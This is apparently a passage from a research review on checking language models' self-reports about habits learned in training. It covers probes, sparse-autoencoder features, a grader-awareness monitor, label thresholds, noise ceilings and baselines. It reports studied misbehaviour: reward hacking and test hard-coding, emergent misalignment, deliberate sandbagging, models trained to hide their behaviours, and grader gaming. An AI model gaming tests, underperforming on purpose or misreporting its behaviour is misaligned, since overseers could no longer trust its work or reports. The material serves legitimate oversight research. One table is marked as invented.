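Researchers can also compare many internal features before and after training to see which ones changed. Unlike probing, this doesn't require them to choose a property in advance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used this method to study why a model finetuned on insecure code or bad advice starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

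They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. It represents each token's activation vector as a combination of 64 features from a dictionary of 2.1 million. They then ran GPT-4o and its finetuned versions on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose after finetuning. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and selected the ten that most increased malicious answers while keeping at most 10% of answers incoherent.

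The strongest of the ten is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the finetuned models. The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Because they selected the features on the same 44 prompts, the size of the effect is probably overstated, but effects in both directions and across several models are unlikely to be due to chance. The feature does not account for everything that went wrong, since steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors.

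The paper also includes RL experiments on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. When graders rewarded inaccurate answers, the model became broadly misaligned, more so in a version without safety training. Another model from the o3-mini family learned to hack unit tests about 80% of the time under a weak grader, while a control trained with a stricter grader almost never tried to. Wang and colleagues examined the RL models' answers and written reasoning. The feature comparisons they report are of GPT-4o models trained on supplied examples, so they don't show that RL changes the same features. The researchers add that longer training may change a model's internal representations enough to require other tools.

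### Grader awareness in RL episodes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that was run on RL episodes. It used part of a natural language autoencoder, a system that translates an activation vector into a short text description. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's RL training and decoded the activations at 50 random tokens in each. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader.

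In about 5% of episodes, the monitor found such reasoning even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. A second classifier looked for signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader, and found them in 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt mentioned grading.

These rates are sensitive to small errors. If one flagged token flags an episode and the monitor wrongly flags one token in 1,000, checking 50 tokens per episode will produce a false alarm in about 5% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), assuming the errors are independent. The true rate could also be higher than the measured 5%, because 50 tokens are a small part of an episode. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that the findings are not just artifacts of the autoencoder, but it does not trust the monitor to give precise rates. The measured 5% is an average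 over training and may not describe the released model.

The monitor detects thoughts about a grader, which may have no effect on what the model does. Anthropic ran a causal check on a related state, awareness of being tested. It suppressed three directions linked to this awareness in 200 simulated scenarios, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Suppressing unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, also increased it, though by less. Suppressing any of these directions degraded output quality to some extent. Without the comparison to unrelated directions, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the model no longer recognising tests.

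### When the probe and the behaviour disagree

Suppose a probe flags 10.8% of a model's answers as hacks, while a careful count finds 1%. If the probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, the two results agree exactly:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.108 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.01

Researchers should therefore correct for the probe's errors first, using error rates measured on the same checkpoint and type of task. If a gap remains, they should read a sample of the answers, because the behavioural grader may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found such a case when they finetuned GPT-4o on answers written by people. Some of the resulting models scored as misaligned even after training on harmless answers, but the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. Many of the answers graded as misaligned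 were close to incoherent or only mildly malicious, and Wang and colleagues concluded that this was probably a different effect.

If the toxic persona feature is more active but the misalignment score is 0%, that is a reason to test more behaviour. This happened when only 5% of the finetuning examples were bad, and also in GPT-4o models finetuned on examples of test hacking. On other tests, the test-hacking models were more likely to state answers that required tools they could not access. If one of these models reported that it was as honest as before, those tests would show that the report was false, while the feature could only suggest where to look.

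Measured behaviour should be the ground truth for a report about behaviour. If a model reports that it does not special-case tests, and a reliable count on the relevant tasks shows that it doesn't, the report is true of those tasks even if the probe's score is high. A report such as "I was thinking about the grader" is about an internal state, so counting outputs can't verify it, and activations are relevant evidence. "I wrote it this way because of the grader" is a causal claim, so checking it requires an intervention such as steering or Contrastive SDF.

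## Turning measured behaviour into a label to score against

Once researchers have a reliable count of what a model does, they must turn it into a label, such as "yes", "38%" or "special-cases tests", before they can score a self-report against it. How they do this can determine whether a report is scored as right or wrong.

### Implanted and measured labels

Researchers can get a label most easily by training a behaviour into a model and using their own description of it as the correct answer. *Introspection Adapters* presents this as a way round the lack of ground-truth labels, which had made it hard to train models to describe themselves on a large scale. The researchers finetuned hundreds of copies of a base model, usually Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each to show one main behaviour. For most kinds of behaviour, they instructed the base model to behave that way, kept the outputs in which a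 judge model found the behaviour, and finetuned a copy on those outputs. Each label was a first-person sentence, such as one saying that the model adds errors when asked to fix spelling. The researchers then trained a single adapter that makes each copy state its label when asked.

They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that each have one of 14 concerning behaviours and were also trained not to confess to it. An automated investigator that could use the adapter made ten guesses about each model. At least one guess matched the label 59% of the time, compared with 53% when it used the next-best tool. The adapter itself produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, but it also produced many false reports, often of behaviours from its own training set.

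An implanted label can be false, because the judge checked the training examples and not the finetuned copy. In one group of models in *Introspection Adapters*, only 6% to 15% of the training examples showed the behaviour, and some of the resulting models never showed it at all but were still labelled as having it. If one of these models denied having the behaviour, its correct answer would be scored as wrong. Leaving these models out of the adapter's training made little difference to its scores, but those scores also rely on implanted labels, so they can't be used to detect this kind of error. An implanted label also omits any habit that the finetuning produced by accident.

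In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) also implanted preferences, but then measured what the models had learned. They used 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for Macbeth's condos included floor area and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random target weight between −100 and +100, and the character always picked the option with the higher weighted total. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights.

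To find the weights that the models had actually learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to the results:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₅*d*₅)))

Here each *d* is A's value on an attribute minus B's, divided by that attribute's range, and each *w* is the weight to be estimated. Suppose condo A is larger than B by half the size range, has lower ceilings by a fifth of the height range, and is otherwise identical. If the weights are 2 for size and 1 for ceiling height, the sum is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the model should choose A about 69% of the time.

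These learned weights correlated with the targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the finetuning had mostly worked, although estimating five weights from 50 choices adds some error. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Answers from the models before finetuning correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo can't explain the result.

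Suppose the target weight for ceiling height was 80 but the model learned the equivalent of 40. A report of "40" would describe the model correctly but be scored as wrong against an implanted label. When Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report more accurately, they still used the target weights as the correct answers. The gaps between learned and target weights probably reflect common sense, such as most people preferring a larger condo, and the researchers did not want a model to improve merely by learning to report those gaps. But they scored the results against the learned weights, on characters left out of this training, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for new kinds of choice, where nobody had implanted weights and only a measured label was available, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

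The same is true of habits learned in RL, where the reward is the closest thing to an implanted label. In the Countdown-Code experiments, a label taken from the reward would have marked truthful denials of cheating as false for six of the eight models.

### Rates and thresholds

After 50 steps of RL that rewarded cheating, gpt-oss-20b hacked 38% of the impossible coding tasks. Suppose it then says "I hack tests". Researchers would mark the report true if they count a habit as present from 20% upwards, but false if they require 50%. The sentence doesn't give a frequency, so neither threshold is wrong in itself. Matching the threshold to the question helps. The answer to "Do you ever hack tests?" is yes even at the original model's rate of 3%, and the answer to "Do you usually hack tests?" is no at 38%. Researchers should also fix the threshold before they see the rate, so that they can't pick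 one to get the result they hoped for.

Thresholds can also turn a small sampling error into the opposite label. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) ask models whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The label is "yes" if the most common behaviour differs before and after the edit. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 used an explicit loop in two of five samples when writing a function to find the largest element in a list. After an edit that required three extra variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it used a loop in all five. The most common behaviour had changed, so the label was "yes" and the model scored zero for predicting "no".

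If the true rate before the edit was 40%, five new samples would include at least three loops about 32% of the time. In those cases, the majority would be the same before and after the edit, so the same prediction would be correct. Resampling is much less likely to change the label in another of their examples, where a misleading sentence in a mathematics problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten samples, but the model predicted that its answer would not change.

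Scoring the prediction against the measured rate avoids the threshold. In a different task, Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code was to call any of a list of built-in functions. It said 92%, but only one of five code samples called any of them. The score was 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or about 0.48. Five samples give only a rough idea of the true rate (the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 72%), but they are enough to reject 92%. A yes-or-no label with a 50% threshold would have scored predictions of 92% and 55% as equally wrong.

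### How much the label covers

"I special-case failing tests", "I game graders" and "I am dishonest" are different claims that need different evidence. To check the first, researchers can count special-casing on coding tasks with visible tests. To check the second, they need several kinds of grader, including some that were not part of training. Marks and colleagues used five held-out reward-model errors for this purpose. To check the third, researchers need cases in which the model asserts something it doesn't believe, so they must establish its beliefs separately. In the MASK test, they do this by first asking the model without any pressure to lie.

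A label can be too broad. Suppose a model special-cases tests but is truthful in conversation, and researchers label it "dishonest" because of its hack rate. If it says "I special-case tests, but I don't lie to users", they would score a correct report as wrong. A label can also be too narrow. Suppose a Countdown-Code model that overwrote tests in the puzzles reports "I write code that only works on the tests". Researchers using the label "edits test files" would score this as wrong, although it describes how such models usually cheated on ordinary programming problems.

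*Introspection Adapters* includes a test that shows how much the choice of label can change the score. The test used a reconstruction, built on Llama 3.3 70B, of the model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never said that it was trying to score well with reward models. Its reports with the adapter therefore score 31% against a list of the habits and zero against a label that names the aim.

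The grading instructions in that study allow quite loose matches. If the label is that a model sandbags on number theory, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability, the grader has to accept "I sandbag on math problems". This makes sense for an auditor, because the report points to the right area. But it wrongly implies that the model also sandbags on algebra and geometry, so anyone relying on it would expect failures that don't happen. The grader also has to accept "I have issues with response length" for a model that writes too much, although the same statement would fit a model that writes too little.

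The researchers had to broaden the label further for two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute. With the adapter, these models typically claimed to fail a certain category of question unless the prompt contained a password. That pattern came from the adapter's training data and did not match the models' actual behaviour. The researchers therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance, which appeared in 33.0% of responses from the two models and 15.8% of responses from comparable AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The broader label revealed a signal that the exact one would have missed, but a single claim is weak evidence because it is only about twice as common in models that sandbag. The researchers also had no harmless models to compare with.

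A label may require knowledge that isn't about the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) classifies nine behavioural tests by how far the scored event depends on a verdict from outside the response. Whether a model calls a forbidden tool depends only on what it does, but whether it answers an exam question correctly also depends on the answer key. A model could therefore predict every answer it would give and still misjudge its accuracy. Labels for hacking can have the same problem, because a model may know what code it would write without knowing that a grader counts this code as a hack. It is therefore fairer to ask the model "Would you hard-code the expected output?" than "Would you cheat?"

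### The noise ceiling

Suppose researchers measure a model's hack rate in many conditions, such as different kinds of coding task, and ask the model to predict each rate. They then compute the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Even a perfect predictor would score below 1, because the measured rates contain sampling error. Its expected score is called the noise ceiling.

Each measured rate is the true rate plus an error. Let *V* be the variance of the true rates across conditions and *S* the average variance of the errors. If the errors are uncorrelated with the true rates, the measured rates have variance *V* + *S*, and their covariance with the true rates is *V*. A perfect predictor gives the true rates, so its correlation with the measured rates is

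ceiling = *V* / (√*V* × √(*V* + *S*)) = √(*V* / (*V* + *S*))

This is the square root of the true variance divided by the total variance. Take an average rate of 20% and a true variance of 0.01, which means that the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With *n* samples per condition, *S* is roughly 0.2 × 0.8 / *n*. Ten samples give *S* = 0.016 and a ceiling of √(0.01/0.026), or about 0.62. A hundred samples give *S* = 0.0016 and a ceiling of about 0.93. (The exact *S* is slightly smaller because the true rates vary, which raises the first ceiling to 0.63.)

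If a model's predictions correlate at 0.40 with the ten-sample rates, their correlation with the true rates is about 0.40/0.62, or 0.65. The same predictions would correlate at about 0.60 with the hundred-sample rates. Two studies can therefore report very different correlations for equally good self-reports just because one took more samples.

To estimate the ceiling, Blandfort and Pawar use the measured rates and sample sizes to simulate pairs of repeat measurements, correlate the two measurements in each pair, and take the square root of the average correlation. Because the measured rates already contain noise, these ceilings may be somewhat too high. Blandfort and Pawar exclude any combination of model and test where the repeats correlate below 0.5, which corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.71. The ten-sample example would fail this rule and would need about 16 samples per condition to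 pass.

This rule removed six combinations. Another nine dropped out because the model never showed the behaviour in any condition. For those nine, "I never do this" may be accurate, but a correlation can't show that, because the measured rate is the same in every condition. Researchers would have to compare the stated rate with the measured one instead.

The ceiling accounts only for sampling error. If a grader mistakes a certain style of legitimate code for a hack, taking more samples raises the ceiling but doesn't correct the label.

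### Which checkpoint the report describes

A report may be wrong about the current model because it fits an earlier one. To check this, researchers can compute its error against both:

error against earlier model = |reported rate − earlier rate|

error against later model = |reported rate − later rate|

If gpt-oss-20b reported after the reward-hacking RL that it hacks 5% of the time, its answer would be 2 percentage points off the earlier model's rate and 33 points off its own current rate. This wouldn't be enough to show that it was describing its earlier self, because any model might give a low number for a bad habit. Researchers would also need to test habits that became rarer in training, which a model describing its earlier self should overstate.

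Blandfort and Pawar tested what happens when training teaches a model about its own behaviour. They gave four models yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behaviour, then finetuned each model to predict how often it would answer yes to questions like these. They focused on what they call the acquiescence gap, which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when affirming it means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". They then tested the predictions on 40 categories left out of training. In this table, every column except the last gives correlations:

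| Model | Original model's predictions and its own behaviour | Finetuned model's predictions and its new behaviour | Finetuned model's predictions and the old behaviour | Size of the change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

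The finetuning changed the behaviour that it was teaching the models to predict. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a finetuned model can partly describe the model it used to be, citing Llama, whose behaviour changed most. The correlations support this conclusion better for Qwen, whose predictions fit its old behaviour more closely than its new behaviour. Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour more closely, even though the measurements of that behaviour were noisier. Correlations also ignore the overall level, so a model whose predictions were all 10 points too low could still have a correlation of 1. The average errors against the old and new behaviour would be more informative.

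Finetuning can also make a model easier to predict. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41 after finetuning. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's behaviour rose too, by 0.12, so some of the improvement probably came from Gemma behaving more like other models.

Zeng and colleagues checked whether outdated labels matter. They used RL to train models to answer questions about themselves, and for most tasks they computed the labels once, from the model before training. In a comparison run, they periodically recomputed the labels from the current checkpoint and found no significant difference in performance. They had expected this because the training changes the weights only slightly. A moderate change in behaviour would also leave most yes-or-no labels the same. They always scored the finished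 model against its own current behaviour, so outdated labels could affect only the training. This would not justify using old labels after RL that changes behaviour as much as gpt-oss-20b's reward-hacking RL did.

A report may also cover only what the latest training added. *Introspection Adapters* tested this with two behaviours. The model described them correctly in 22% and 26% of its answers when the researchers added them after training the adapter, but in 8% and 10% when they were already in the base model throughout the adapter's training. A model could therefore report the effects of its last round of RL fairly well and still miss habits from earlier rounds. To catch this, researchers have to label what the current model does as well as what changed between checkpoints.

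## What a self-report must beat to count as self-knowledge

Suppose a coding model reports that it cheats on 35% of impossible tasks, and the measured rate is 38%. The report is accurate, but the model could have produced it without self-knowledge. It may give the same figure for every habit, or it may have learned from articles about AI that models trained on code tend to cheat. Researchers can turn each explanation into a predictor and check whether the self-report predicts the measured rate better.

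### The most common answer

When a behaviour is rare, a base-rate predictor is hard to beat. If editing the prompt changes a model's answer on 5% of items, a rule that always predicts "no change" scores 95%. Zeng and colleagues, whose benchmark asks models to predict such changes, therefore report a skill score:

skill = score of the self-reports − score of the base-rate predictor

On yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks, the base-rate predictor gives whichever answer is most often correct for the model being tested. On numerical tasks it gives the model's average measured rate, and on free-text tasks it scores zero.

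A model can have a high raw score but negative skill on numerical tasks, where the score is 1 minus the squared error. Suppose a feature appears in 0% of a model's answers to half the prompts and in 20% of its answers to the other half. Predicting 10% every time scores 0.99. A model that reports 30% every time scores 0.95, so its skill is −0.04.

The benchmark has nine tasks. In some, the model predicts whether, or how often, an edit will change its answer. In others, it predicts its own accuracy, names the part of a prompt that affects its answer most, or writes an edit that would change the answer. The prompts cover school mathematics, programming, harmful requests and social bias. The researchers establish the ground truth by sampling the model several times on the relevant prompts, and they ask for the self-report separately.

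One prompt asked Claude Opus 4.7 how many hours two people would need for a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle, and told it to give a smaller number than the calculation suggested. The model reported that this instruction affected its answer most, but it had ignored the instruction in all five samples, and removing the instruction changed nothing. Removing the request for hours changed all five answers, mostly from 1 to 60. The report was a sensible guess about how an obedient assistant would respond, but it was wrong about this model.

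DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average skill of the 18 models, at 0.147. Zeng and colleagues compare this with a maximum of 1, but skill can't exceed 1 minus the base-rate predictor's score. If the base-rate predictor scores 0.75 on a task, perfect reports have a skill of only 0.25. The models are therefore closer to the best possible result than they would be if the maximum were 1, but we can't tell how close from the leaderboard average.

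RL on self-prediction tasks raised the average skill of all three models in the main training experiment (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b). Positive skill shows that the answers contain information about individual items, but that information need not be about the model. For example, anyone can predict that adding "answer in French" to a prompt will change the answer.

### What AI assistants usually do

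In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's self-reports describe that model in particular or AI assistants in general. They ran nine behavioural tests on nine models. Three of the models were run both with and without reasoning, which makes twelve entries. Each test has several conditions, and each model predicts its own rate of the tested behaviour in every condition.

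The reward-hacking test, for example, consists of exam questions that show a point value for each option. The option worth the most points is one the model believes is wrong, and the measured rate is how often the model picks it. Each exam subject is one condition.

The generic-subject control asks the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the answer predicts the model's behaviour as well as its self-report does, the self-report gives no evidence of self-knowledge. These are the correlations, across conditions, with the model's measured behaviour:

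| Source of the prediction | Average over all tests | Reward-hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Answer about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Report about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Answer about AI agents in general, with the exact items | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 | 0.53 |
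| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.89 |

The models scored higher when shown the exact items, but not when asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. With the items shown, self-reports scored 0.03 lower than answers about AI agents in general (95% interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher). The study detected no improvement in larger models, although its interval does not rule out a modest one.

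The comparison with other models' reports is uneven because that row averages the answers of several models, which cancels some of their individual errors, while each self-report comes from one model. A fairer test compares each model's answers with its own behaviour and then with that of other models, one at a time. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02.

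While developing their methods, Blandfort and Pawar found larger advantages of 0.21 on PropensityBench, which measures the use of forbidden tools, and 0.17 on a test of factual knowledge. On the data they had set aside for the final evaluation, the advantages were −0.11 and 0.03. A self-advantage on one test is therefore weak evidence until it appears again on new data.

The generic-subject control also has a weakness, because a model asked about AI agents may imagine itself. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the text around the test items so that it never addressed the model as "you". Six of the models then scored 0.37 when asked about themselves and 0.38 when asked about AI agents, so that wording doesn't explain the result. But the items could still prompt a model to work out its own response. When the researchers asked models to predict another, named model's results on the knowledge test,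 the answers correlated at 0.21 with the named model's behaviour and at 0.28 with the answering model's own. An answer about AI agents in general may therefore contain some information about the model that gives it, and a self-report that only matches this control could still reflect self-knowledge.

### How much there is to know

A model can show self-knowledge only where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in its behaviour is its own:

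model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / ceiling)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. On the reward-hacking test, *r* averages 0.89. A noise ceiling of 0.94 would give 1 − (0.89/0.94)², or about 0.10, which matches the reported share. The share is about 0.04 for factual knowledge and as high as 0.97 for a test in which the model acts as an airline agent and customers press it to break company policy.

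The models found mostly the same subjects tempting, so a failure to beat the controls on reward hacking is weak evidence about whether models could know themselves. The airline test leaves far more for a model to know about itself, and reports with the items reached only 0.11 there. However, the models saw just the opening of each long interaction, and the final evaluation had only seven conditions.

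Like any correlation, the share also does not reflect the overall level of behaviour. If RL made one model hack 50 percentage points more often in every subject, its model-specific share would not change, even though a self-report about RL should mention the increase.

Blandfort and Pawar also measured how much self-reports add to predictions made from other models' behaviour. Reports based on a description added nothing detectable (a partial correlation of 0.04, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.14). Reports based on the exact items added a little (0.12, from 0.05 to 0.20). This small gain could come from self-knowledge, or from a general skill at reading test items that isn't reflected in the other models' behaviour.

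### Another model with the same record

A model may also report correctly because it has seen a record of its own behaviour. In that case, another model with the same record should do just as well. Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates from some conditions, and the models' predictions for the remaining conditions correlated at 0.19 with their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records, reached 0.28. Sonnet might be better at analysing records, so the researchers also had six of the models read one another's. Given the relevant record, a model predicted its own behaviour no better than it predicted another model's (0.24 and 0.25).

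In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a stronger version of this test, called cross-prediction. They finetuned one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. They then finetuned a second model to predict the first, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does on new kinds of prompt, it has used information that the examples do not contain. Researchers call this privileged access.

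Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Because each model had the advantage in predicting itself, one model being more capable can't explain the results. A shortage of examples of Llama's behaviour doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy either, since that accuracy levelled off at 35.2% as examples were added.

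A second experiment is closer to the situation after RL. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about its own behaviour. On held-out prompts where the finetuning changed its answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had partly followed the change.

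The advantage did not extend to every behaviour. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would give in to a user's hint or doubt, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting the same thing about Llama. Both beat the 50% base rate, so Llama's predictions were useful but gave no sign of privileged access. When predicting a property of a long answer, such as the sentiment of a film review, models often did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

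Later studies challenge the result more directly. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on CHIVE's findings about how edits change either the model's own behaviour or the other model's. The model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as that other model did. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen predicted how often edits would change Llama's answers better than Llama did, but when Qwen was paired with gpt-oss-20b, the models had an advantage in predicting their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models were no better than other models at judging whether their own texts had been sampled at a high or low temperature.

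Some evidence does suggest that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models do, even when those models are stronger. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models needed less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed.

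Much of this may be reconciled if a model can work out a short answer internally and then read off a property of it, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts this as privileged access because the prompt alone doesn't reveal the answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations is different, because the model doesn't compute that rate while processing any single prompt. If they are right, the success of Binder and colleagues' models at predicting the second character of their own answers gives little reason to expect a model to know its hack rate. But neither study tested habits from a known round of RL, and the two models that Karvonen and colleagues trained were small. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in Binder and colleagues' study, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points, so small models may be a poor choice for testing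 self-knowledge.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* also describes a stricter standard, under which a self-report must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of compute. Sampling the model once takes little compute, but a self-report of a propensity can easily beat it, because a single sample gives an estimated rate of either 0% or 100%. Asking another model about AI assistants in general takes about as much compute as asking for a self-report, and Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that it is much harder to beat.

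### The model's own report before training

If a model gives the same report before and after training, the report can't be evidence that the model detected what training changed. Researchers therefore need to ask both checkpoints the same question and compare the change in the report with the change in the measured rate of the behavior.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, made this kind of comparison with three sizes of GPT-4.1, using supervised finetuning rather than RL. They first finetuned the models on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful. They then finetuned the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

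To measure harmfulness, the researchers collected ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts, had GPT-4.1 rate them, and kept only the most harmful answer to each prompt. The resulting score, from 0 to 1, reflects how harmful a model's worst answers are, not how often it is harmful. The researchers also asked the models to describe themselves, for example as harmless or harmful, and converted the answers to the same scale.

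More harmful models tended to rate themselves as more harmful, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across all 15 models. A model that always called itself harmless could not have produced this pattern. Harmfulness averaged 0.07 in the original models and 0.71 in the models that had learned wrong trivia answers, which rated their own harmfulness at 0.62. Realignment lowered their harmfulness to 0.43 and their self-rating to 0.14. In the models trained on code, it lowered harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.24 and the self-rating from 0.36 to 0.23.

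The self-reports tracked the second change less closely than the correlation suggests. Realignment brought the largest trivia model down to 0.18, so the two smaller ones still averaged about 0.55. But the mean self-rating across all three was 0.14, so the smaller two can't have rated themselves above 0.21 on average. The scales are not strictly comparable, but anyone relying on the self-ratings would have greatly overestimated how well realignment worked on the smaller models.

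Finetuning may also have taught the models to talk like a harmful character without giving them any knowledge of their own behaviour, and Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned their self-descriptions this way. Asking the same models to rate AI assistants in general would help test this. If those ratings rose and fell as much as the self-ratings, the models would have changed how they describe any AI. Similarly, Betley and colleagues' risk-seeking models attributed some risk-seeking to other people.

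### Applying the baselines to RL

After coding RL, a model can easily guess that it hacks tests. Models can learn from published research that coding models do this, and the RL shows them tasks with tests. An unusual habit is harder to guess, so a correct report of it is stronger evidence of self-knowledge. Suppose a model that knows its habits always reports them, while a model that guesses would mention test hacking 60% of the time and adding blessings to its answers 1% of the time. A correct report then multiplies the odds that the model knows its habits by about 1.7 (1/0.6) for test hacking and by 100 (1/0.01) for blessings.

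The following table shows how the baselines would apply to one model after RL. All its figures are invented:

| Habit | Measured before | Measured after | Report before | Report after | Trained model's answer about AI assistants in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-codes test outputs | 3% | 40% | 5% | 35% | 35% |
| Adds a blessing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 1% |
| Asks a clarifying question | 50% | 10% | 45% | 45% | 50% |

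The report on hard-coding is 5 points off, and it rose along with the behaviour. But the answer about AI assistants in general is just as close, so the model may have become more inclined to say that AI hard-codes tests. The report on blessings is less accurate, at 10 points off, but it is much better evidence of self-knowledge because the answer about AI assistants in general is 59 points off. The report on clarifying questions did not change, although the habit had nearly disappeared.

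Averaged over the three habits, the self-reports are off by about 17 points and the generic answers by about 35. Almost all of this advantage comes from the blessings. Researchers should therefore report the comparison for each habit and test enough unusual habits that one lucky answer can't determine the result.

Someone who knows how a model was trained can easily guess even an unusual habit. If the RL rewarded blessings, an outsider who had read the grader's instructions would also predict them. A better test uses models that went through the same training but behave differently, such as the eight Countdown-Code models, of which only two learned to cheat. If their self-reports singled out the right two, knowledge of the setup could not explain it. Someone who knew that exactly two cheated would have a 1 in 28 chance of guessing which two.

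Repeated runs from the same starting model allow an even closer comparison. In Khursheed and colleagues' study, one such run produced a model that chose the cheeses listed in its constitution almost every time, while another produced a model that chose them about half the time. Both models had learned from the same documents that they prefer those cheeses, so if they merely repeated the documents, they would claim the preference equally strongly. If each model's report matched its own rate, the documents, the training recipe and general knowledge of AI would not explain the difference between the reports.

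## How questions, metrics and graders move the score

Two research teams could question the same checkpoint, measure the same behaviour and still report very different accuracy if they differ in how they word the question, which statistic they use, how they treat refusals or how lenient their grader is. These choices don't change the model's behaviour, but they can determine whether a self-report appears to beat the baselines.

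### Asking for a rate or for a comparison

Blandfort and Pawar asked models in how many of 100 situations of a given kind they would take a certain action, and these direct self-reports gave the correlation of 0.04. The researchers also described two situations at a time and asked the model in which one it would be more likely to take the action. Rankings built from these choices gave a correlation of 0.22.

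The forced choice helps partly because a model that has to pick one of two situations can't deny both. On PropensityBench, the test of forbidden tool use, every model answered the direct question with practically zero for every situation, and the reports averaged 42 percentage points too low. With the forced choice, the correlation rose from 0 to 0.21. On the reward-hacking test, however, it rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. Paired comparisons also can't be used to check a claim like "I rarely hack", because they rank situations without measuring how often the model hacks in each. A model that hacks 1% of the time in one situation and 2% in another should make the same choice as one that hacks 60% and 90% of the time.

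Survey researchers use list experiments for questions that people are reluctant to answer truthfully. Some respondents see a list of harmless behaviours, others see the same list with the sensitive one added, and everyone says only how many apply to them. The difference between the two average counts estimates how common the sensitive behaviour is without anyone having to admit to it. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with six models on four tests. The answers had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour (95% interval from −0.09 to 0.10), so deniability did not help.

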